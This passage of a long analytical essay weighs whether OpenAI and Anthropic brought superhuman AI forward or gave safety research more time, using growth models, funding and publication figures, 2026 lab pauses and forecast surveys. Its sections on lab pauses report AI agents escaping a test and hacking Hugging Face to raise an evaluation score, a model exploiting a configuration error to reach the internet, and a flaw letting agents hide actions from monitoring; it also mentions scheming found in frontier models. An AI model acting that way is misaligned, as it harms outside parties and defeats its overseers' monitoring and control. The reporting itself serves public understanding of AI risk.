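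One participant in the debate noticed a weak point in the argument while restating it. Language models may always come a fairly predictable time before AGI, because they are impressive and useful enough to drive the rest of its development. If so, a lab that produces them two years early also brings AGI forward by about two years, and nobody gains time to prepare. The participant thought this was the most likely possibility.

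The growth model leads to the same conclusion. If the first useful models and superhuman AI each arrive when the field reaches some level of effort, a lab's share effect brings both forward equally and leaves the preparation time between them unchanged. A lasting growth effect shortens that time. Raising growth from 0.30 to 0.33 would cut it from 23 years to about 21. A lab therefore lengthens preparation time only if it brings early models forward without attracting much extra money to the field. The two years after GPT-3 fit that description better than the years after ChatGPT.

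### OpenAI's case for hurrying

In early 2023, OpenAI made a related argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which says that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models and that people and governments need time to adjust to each new system. *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a forum discussion of the essay, quotes its most controversial passage, in which Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. If AGI came soon, labs would find it easier to coordinate and there would be less of a compute overhang, so the final stages would be slower and researchers would have more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

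The essay covers this in only a few sentences. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by two outsiders who were not fully convinced, explains the argument in more detail. They accept that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be even better, but they think a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 there were only a handful of frontier labs, all Western, and most took the risks seriously. Later there might be more labs, including Chinese ones, and much cheaper hardware. A month during takeoff is also more useful than a month before it, because researchers can test very powerful systems and governments tend to regulate things only after they exist. So it could make sense to give up some time before takeoff in exchange for a smaller amount of time during it.

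According to this argument, waiting is the danger, which is uncomfortable for someone who expects superhuman AI to be decades away. One reader of Altman's essay suggested that if everyone stopped work on AGI for ten years, hardware might improve so much that AGI could then run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

One objection is that a company can choose to move faster but can't ensure that takeoff will be slow. OpenAI's claim about coordination has also become less convincing. The number of serious competitors grew, as OpenAI feared, but partly because of ChatGPT, so OpenAI might have had fewer rivals to coordinate with if it had moved more slowly. By 2026 several American companies were almost level, with Chinese labs not far behind.

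Some readers suspected that Altman was justifying what he already wanted to do. He later tried to raise money for making more AI chips, which is odd for someone worried about a compute overhang. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had described delaying GPT-4 to avoid speeding up the race, which doesn't fit a strategy of short timelines either. Astral Codex Ten compared the essay to ExxonMobil promising to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

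### Was 2023 too early to slow down?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants labs to slow down now, but he still thinks slowing down in 2023 would have been a mistake. He says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cheating, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria." He considers current models much more useful for this research. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

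Amodei is right about some kinds of research, though he was running a frontier lab in 2023 and had good reason to dislike a slowdown then. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found scheming in five of six frontier models, according to *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026). Nobody could have studied scheming properly in GPT-2, which had trouble keeping a story consistent.

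Other research needed much less. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI on people's preferences, using simulated robots and Atari games. In March 2020 Chris Olah's team at OpenAI published "Circuits", which traced how an image-recognition network detects things like curves and dogs' heads. This was an early success for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Both came before the GPT-3 paper and led to methods that people now use on language models, so it can't be true that nearly all earlier alignment work was a dead end.

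Researchers still had a lot to learn from older models. In early 2023, one researcher told Scott Alexander that speeding up AI development had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. An AI safety researcher replied that it hadn't made sense even then, because nobody understood the inner workings of AlexNet or AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

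Preparation for different problems starts at different times. If deception is the hardest problem, most of the years OpenAI gained by building GPT-3 early were of little direct use, because GPT-3 was too weak to show it. Building GPT-3 early helped with deception only if it also brought forward the models of 2024 to 2026. But those models now help to build their successors, so anything that brought them forward probably brought forward the arrival of superhuman AI too.

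### Years at the start and years at the end

The strongest reason to worry about a growth effect is that it also shortens the final years before superhuman AI, when safety researchers have the most informative models. Suppose five years pass between nearly superhuman AI and superhuman AI, and that researchers learn five times as much from one of those years as from a year with GPT-3. If the field's growth rate rises from 0.30 to 0.33, the five years shrink to about four and a half. Researchers then lose as much learning as they would get from about 2.3 years with GPT-3, which is more than the two years they gained by having GPT-3 early.

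People who defend moving fast early on use the same idea to reach the opposite conclusion. A commenter on the outsiders' essay guessed that pausing AI for six months in 2023 would take away three months later, because a compute overhang would build up during the pause. The pause would then do more harm than good if a later month were worth more than twice as much as an early one. Another commenter thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research. At that rate, the three months lost would be worth thirty early months, five times as much as the six gained.

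All these ratios are guesses. The calculation also assumes that faster progress early leads to slower progress later, as the overhang argument predicts. If early success instead brings in investors who keep the field growing faster, the world loses time in both periods. The evidence since ChatGPT looks more like this second case.

Some preparation can't wait until good models exist. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building an AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time. A commenter on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* asked in 2017 what would happen if protection against superintelligence required worldwide political change, which might take generations. Useful work of that kind could have begun in 2015, so each year by which OpenAI brought superhuman AI closer left one less year to do it.

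### What happened to safety research

Hoffman feared that OpenAI would draw money and people away from long-run alignment work, but the field had very little money and very few people when OpenAI started. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that organisations trying to reduce the risks of superintelligence spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. At the end of 2016, the largest technical group, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI had about one.

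Funding has since grown greatly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that grants totaled about $111 million in 2024. The amounts for the funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because one fund passes it to another. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

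Definitions of AI safety spending vary a lot. The 2024 total counts $64 million from Open Philanthropy, but *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published by the same organisation under its new name, Coefficient Giving, reports $168 million for that year, including security and programmes to bring people into the field. It reports $351 million for 2025, and Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is larger than the 2024 estimate for the whole field. It went to a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had gone from OpenAI to DeepMind before GPT-3.

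Even allowing generously for changing definitions, spending on safety grew faster than AI investment as a whole. It rose more than eightyfold from 2016 to 2025, while corporate AI investment took twelve years to grow fortyfold. Safety funding in 2025 was still only about 0.1% of that year's corporate AI investment.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly. By one count, AI safety organisations had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, including those working on policy. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. These figures suggest that labs hired faster than safety organisations, although the safety count leaves out many academics and people at ordinary companies.

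In the same count, technical safety staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010. If that growth continued until superhuman AI arrived, one extra year would add roughly 21% to all the technical safety work that people could do beforehand, because most of the work would come near the end. Gaining or losing one year in 23 therefore matters more than it appears to.

Publications are the clearest sign that better models brought people into AI safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify nearly 56,000 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts.

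| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

GPT-3 had little visible effect on these conferences. The big increase came in 2024, about when papers begun after ChatGPT's release would have started to appear. This weakens the preparation-time argument as a defence of GPT-3, because having a useful model early doesn't help much if hardly anyone uses it. The argument is much stronger for ChatGPT, which seems to have drawn many researchers into safety work as well as attracting investors.

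Money from safety funders doesn't seem to have caused most of the increase. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that the researchers could check had one. Many of the others probably came from people who already studied neural networks and turned to language models when the rest of their field did. Some of this work would have happened under another name. Some of it, such as stopping chatbots from giving offensive answers, may do little to prepare for superhuman AI.

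*Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research group that tracks scientific publications, uses a broader definition and counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. Output grew by 312% over the period but was still only about 2% of AI research.

Hoffman was more accurate about the particular kind of work he wanted to protect. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents that MIRI specialised in, accounts for 27 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, compared with 657 on interpretability. In 2024 MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy. Some researchers had moved from MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI as early as 2016. OpenAI contributed to this shift largely by showing that language models worked, which persuaded people that abstract theories of agents were less relevant. Little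 was lost unless superhuman AI turns out to need those theories, in which case many people stopped working on them too early.

Funding for AI governance work was already growing quickly before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes an explosion in this funding after the release, but its own figures rise from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023, with the fastest percentage growth in 2022. It is hard to imagine governments, however, acting as soon as they did without ChatGPT. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, and several other countries later set up institutes of their own.

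Safety funding also increasingly depends on the success of the labs. The Next Web reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects fortunes made in AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Only part of that would go to safety. Both labs are also among the direct backers of a £27 million alignment fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A lab that speeds up AI can therefore help pay for safety work. But a fall in AI shares could cut that money just when researchers need it, and people may hesitate to criticise the companies that made their funders rich.

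### The Open Philanthropy grant

The grant that Hoffman complained about was for $30 million over three years. At $10 million a year, it was more than the whole safety field had spent in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger grant. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other board member.

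Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research. Open Philanthropy also hoped that working with a leading lab would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who wanted to do it.

The reasoning depended on the possibility that superhuman AI was not decades away. Open Philanthropy thought its AI work would matter most if transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution's, arrived within 20 years. In that case, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to become "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so a relationship with OpenAI seemed more useful than funding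 any particular line of research.

Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but it is less clear that the board seat achieved much. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, the board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days, which critics of the grant cite as proof that it bought little control. They also think the association encouraged people to take jobs at OpenAI and made the company look safer than it was. The grant page discloses that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both of whom worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The decision was therefore not made at arm's length, though none of this shows that it was wrong.

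The grant diverted a modest amount of money. Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety by the time of the 2024 funding estimate, so the OpenAI grant was about 9% of the total. Hoffman also worried about the diversion of time and attention, which are harder to measure. A lab's priorities can also change easily. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team the following May, after the team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left.

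### From publishing to secrecy

The commenter who expected OpenAI to improve the culture of AI research had a good case in 2017, when OpenAI published most of what it did. But the company was already becoming more cautious. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but by March 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement between them. OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In 2023 it released GPT-4 without revealing the model's size, training data or methods, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Altman wrote in an essay that year that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness."

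Secrecy probably slows competitors a little, though DeepSeek matched much of o1's performance in about four months without a description of the method. Secrecy can also slow safety research. Outsiders can question a private model through a website, but they can't examine its internal numbers, which interpretability research requires. They have had to rely on models that other companies release, such as Meta's Llama and models from Chinese labs.

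OpenAI did not create this culture of secrecy alone. DeepMind had also kept quiet about Gopher, and companies have good commercial reasons to hide how a valuable product works. OpenAI's influence is easier to see in the safety methods it published. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on training models from human preferences and closely related methods in 2021, and 1,777 in 2025. But these methods also make chatbots more useful and easier to sell, so even companies that didn't care about safety had a strong reason to copy them.

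A better test is whether labs will accept a practice that puts them at a disadvantage. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly urged developers to preserve people's ability to monitor models' written reasoning. A lab might get better results by training models to think in a form nobody can read. If OpenAI and its rivals kept their models' reasoning readable, safety researchers would have a useful way to catch deception, even if superhuman AI arrived on the same date.

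## What a delay at one lab does

A lab gives up more by stopping a training run or holding back a finished model than by keeping its models' reasoning readable. OpenAI and Anthropic have each stopped a training run or held back a finished model, and the results are the closest thing to an experiment on whether one lab can change when superhuman AI arrives. Nearly all the cases come from 2026, when AI models were already doing part of the research, so they are better evidence about a lab close to building superhuman AI than about one decades away from it.

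### Claude in 2022

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished training a chatbot called Claude. Amodei worried that releasing it would set off a race, so the company kept it private and continued testing it, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Anthropic delayed only the release of Claude 1. NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* quotes a podcast interview in which Amodei said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay.

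By holding back Claude, Anthropic gave the world a few extra months at most, because the delay stopped mattering once OpenAI released ChatGPT. The gain may have been smaller, since a chatbot from a little-known start-up might not have caused the rush that ChatGPT did. But if Claude would have caused it, Anthropic delayed the whole burst of spending that followed, which matters more than delaying one model. Outsiders can't test this, and the account of when Claude was ready comes from Anthropic.

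### Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that until then only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reports that there were about 50 partners, including Google, a direct competitor.

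Anthropic appeared to have a real lead when it held Mythos back. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Mythos scored 77.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7, according to the company figures in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). Rivals carried on as usual. Meta released a new frontier model the day after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and OpenAI was preparing a large new model of its own. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Anthropic said that by then the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could nearly match Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

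Anthropic's sacrifice was mostly commercial. The restriction applied to customers, while Anthropic's own researchers could keep working. By the company's own measure, the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, a period that includes all four months of the delay. R&D World also suspects that Anthropic was short of chips and could not have served Mythos to everyone anyway. Anyone could see that Mythos was not on sale, so this delay is easier to check than most, but outsiders can't confirm the February date or the motive.

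Keeping a model from the public can still slow competitors who would have learned from it. ChinaTalk argues that if American labs hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two sides' best models may hardly change. One lab can't do this alone, because its competitors can learn from other American labs' models instead.

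Governments can hold back several labs at once. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, American export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

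OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold at that point, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI had also stopped its frontier models from doing research that involved running code or accessing the internet, and was letting that work resume case by case. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company said the new security requirements had caused significant costs and delays, and that extra monitoring would increase the computing needed for monitored work by about 20%.

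None of this is visible in what OpenAI released. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, about two weeks after the announcement. A few days later, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports. Both models might have arrived sooner without the pause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much. Reuters asked OpenAI when the two weeks had begun and got no answer, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*.

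OpenAI paused a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause was shorter, but this time OpenAI also stopped using its frontier models internally, in addition to stopping reinforcement learning on them, so they could not help with research either. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Just before that, it had halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers were worried about it.

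Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the middle of the 11 days, without waiting for OpenAI. METR's staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, gathering the evidence that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

The dates of both pauses come from OpenAI. Outside evaluators have seen some of the security work, but not enough to vouch for it. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

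### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

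Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, when a new model advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Its other work continued, including smaller-scale research and sales of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

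Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody can check the six-week delay, because outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. The writer accepts that there was some delay. Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its prospectus for investors on 26 October, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Still, companies often miss their own dates, and an outsider can't tell a sacrifice from an ordinary slip. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. They could settle the question if Anthropic let them see the schedule and publish what they found.

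Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are so close together. The delay did not alarm investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of the rise probably came from index funds, which had to buy the newly listed stock at the close.

### Two or three days

The day after Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing AI down, published estimates of what Anthropic's steps would do. The group's simulation follows a leading lab over time. Its main inputs are the lab's compute and staff, how the lab divides its compute between training, experiments and running AI models, and how much research speeds up as models improve. The forecasters use their own best guesses for that speedup, then change one policy and compare the resulting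 dates.

The simulation depends on recursive self-improvement, where better models write code and choose experiments faster, leading to still better models. Two milestones mark how far this has gone. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is as good as the best humans at AI research, so the lab no longer needs people for it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work, which makes it close to superhuman AI in the ordinary sense.

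Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Step | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | 2–3 days (for "dangerous capabilities" in general) | |
| 14-day wait before each new model may aid research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait before each new model may aid research | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

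So a six-week stoppage causes a delay of a few days, while a two-week wait causes one of up to a month. The six-week stoppage has less effect because it stops only one stage of the work. Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better methods, the chips they had reserved can run other experiments, and the January run will benefit from whatever they find. They can also keep improving existing models with reinforcement learning, which accounted for most of the difference between GPT-4o and o1. If the simulation is right, Anthropic makes up about 94% of the six weeks. A lab that stopped all research would lose nearly all six weeks.

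The 14-day wait applies to every new model, and it interrupts the feedback in which each model speeds up research on the next. Suppose a lab builds six generations of models, each takes the same amount of research, and each makes research 50% faster. If the first takes 120 days, the second takes 80, the third 53 and the sixth 16.

Now the lab has to wait 14 days before using each new model for research. Meanwhile, it keeps working with the previous model at two-thirds of the speed the new one would allow, so it loses about 4.7 days per generation. The lab is two weeks late after three generations and four weeks late after six.

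With a 75-day wait, the lab is 2.5 months late after three generations and about 4.3 months late after six. By the end, each generation would take less than 75 days without the wait, so the lab starts building the next model before it may use the last one. The sixth generation takes about 34 days instead of 16. These delays are close to Lifland's medians but don't confirm them, because different guesses about the speed-up would give different delays.

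If each generation made research only 10% faster, for example, the 14-day wait would set research back by a total of about four days after three generations and eight days after six. The old model would be nearly as useful as the new one, so a lab would hardly mind waiting. AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage in *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals. A waiting rule slows AI most when progress is fastest and most dangerous, and people who doubt that AI will ever speed up its own development can accept the rule because they expect it to cause little delay.

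The same group also considered limiting compute. In one version, labs would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. This would slow progress more at first and less later than a rule that labs may use only models at least nine months old for research. The forecasters would rather have most of the extra time late, when there are smarter models to study and to help with the research.

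### How strong is the feedback?

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence that the feedback has begun, but its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published report.

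Others think the usual forecasts exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares these forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Forecasters often measure progress by the length of the tasks AI can finish, meaning how long a person would take to do them. On OpenAI's real work, the length of task that AI finished 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, implied. Research is messier than benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

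If Naam is right, waiting periods would delay the milestones by less than Lifland estimates, though the milestones would also be further away to begin with. METR measured well-specified tasks, so its finding and Naam's can both be true. AI may speed up that kind of research work a lot while people still have to do the rest.

Lifland cautions that the figures are the middles of wide distributions. Those for the 60–90 day wait "generously" assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In practice, labs might argue about which improvements count, or shift work into exempt safety research. Lifland also thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Even if the effect were several times the estimated two or three days, it would be much shorter than six weeks.

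### One lab waiting, or all of them

Only Anthropic has adopted the six-week delay and the 14-day wait. Amodei wants a law to impose the 60–90 day wait on every American frontier lab. When one lab waits alone, the simulation estimates how much longer that lab takes to reach TED-AI, but the first TED-AI is delayed only until some other lab gets there. If Anthropic would have reached TED-AI ten days before OpenAI, a four-week delay at Anthropic would put off the first TED-AI by only ten days. If Anthropic would have come second, its delay would not change when the first TED-AI arrives, unless OpenAI had been learning from Anthropic.

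A law that bound all American labs would remove this limit, and the date would then depend on China. American labs would lose some of their lead, but less than the length of the delay, because Chinese labs would have less American work to learn from. Lifland accepts this but still thinks domestic rules are not enough. The group thinks making superhuman AI safe could take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would have to agree to slow down.

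Lifland's estimate also makes it harder to understand how the six weeks could be "very substantial". A model released six weeks late loses six weeks of sales, and customers may go to a competitor. But if Anthropic's research falls only two or three days behind, its position relative to other labs barely changes. Either the simulation leaves out something important about pretraining, or Amodei was mainly describing a commercial cost.

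The largest effect of such a delay might be on other labs' behaviour. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to win over recruits and customers. He says this works best for the leading company, though he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while also urging them to be careful. If OpenAI and Google both copied the 14-day wait, Anthropic would have moved the arrival date by weeks instead of days. Neither did so in the first days after the announcement. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI asked every frontier lab to commit to never building a superintelligence it could not control, but its proposal included no timetable or means of enforcement.

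### Why labs say they can't slow down alone

Four months earlier, 1,386 employees of the frontier labs had signed a statement explaining why they did not expect any company to slow down much by itself. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, but says that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." The signatories, who included Amodei, Kaplan, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

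Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but each lab does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. The comparison fits the estimates above fairly well, because a lab that waits alone bears all the losses from waiting, while its rivals limit how much time the world gains.

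Anthropic changed its rules for this reason. In 2023 it had promised to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and Kaplan said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026). Governments use the same argument about one another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause."

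Yet within weeks of the statement, OpenAI had paused part of its training without waiting for anyone, and Anthropic followed with a delay of its own. So labs can slow down alone, at least for a while. They do it most readily after a frightening incident, or when most of their research can continue. People who run labs also have an interest in believing that they couldn't stop, since it excuses them from trying, but they may still be right about longer pauses. No frontier lab has stopped all its research for even a month, so nobody knows how much ground it would lose.

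### A delay decades before the goal

None of this applies straightforwardly to a lab in 2016, or to one in 2026 if superhuman AI is still decades away. A rule about which models may help with research would have done nothing when OpenAI started, because no AI model could do much research. Today's waiting periods would also have little effect for years if the feedback stayed weak.

A waiting rule that remained in force would have its effect later. Adding recursive self-improvement can greatly change even a distant forecast. When Davidson added it to a well-known forecast based on compute trends in 2023, the median date for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* In a world like that, AI takes over research in the final years, and a 60–90 day wait at that point might add the same two to five months that Lifland expects from a wait in the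 near future.

The effect of a single early pause depends on whether it also postpones growth. In the growth model, if the whole field lost the first six weeks of thirty years of work and then grew on its original schedule, superhuman AI would arrive about eight minutes later. If all later growth also started six weeks late, the delay would be six weeks. Real pauses fall somewhere between these cases. Putting off one training run in 2016 would have been close to the eight-minute case. Withholding Claude in 2022 could have had a larger effect, even though Anthropic kept working, because it may have delayed the rush of investors and rivals into the field.

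Rivals' current positions are also less informative over a long period. In 2026, a delay at one lab can put off superhuman AI only until a competitor a few months behind catches up. Over twenty years, a lab's present competitors may fail or merge and new ones may appear, so nobody can say today which lab would catch up during a pause.

A lab would also have to keep its promise for all that time. Anthropic's promise to pause if its models became too dangerous lasted less than two and a half years.

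## Forecasts and insiders' estimates

When OpenAI launched, most AI researchers thought machines that could do everything people do were decades away. Forecasts have become much shorter since then, but that doesn't prove the labs brought the date closer.

### Surveys from 2012 to 2023

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of experts from 2012 and 2013. The median estimates were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The term meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard than superhuman AI.

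Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, under which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." That includes physical work, so in one respect the definition is more demanding than that of superhuman AI. In May and June 2016, about six months after OpenAI's launch, they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied.

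AI Impacts repeated the survey with almost the same questions in 2022 and 2023. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) report the results. Between the original survey and the first repeat, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a survey with slightly different wording, which they reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

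| When | Who answered | Threshold | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AI experts | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2019 | AI and machine-learning researchers | Every task or almost every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 (first reported as 2059) |
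| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |

OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but their forecast date hardly moved. Zhang and colleagues asked some of the 2016 respondents again, and that group's combined forecast went from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to mean much. Then, in the fourteen months that included ChatGPT's release, the surveys' forecast date moved 13 years earlier.

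All these dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which they thought machines would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reaching the threshold, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half estimated the chance of it happening within 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The reported date combines both sets of answers. Respondents asked when machines could do every *occupation* gave 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

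### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Experts on one regularly surveyed panel still give dates for AGI around the middle of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May 2026 survey in which the institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that could outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of a person.

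The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it did, expected it by 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, said 2047. The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, they gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and even odds only by the late 2050s.

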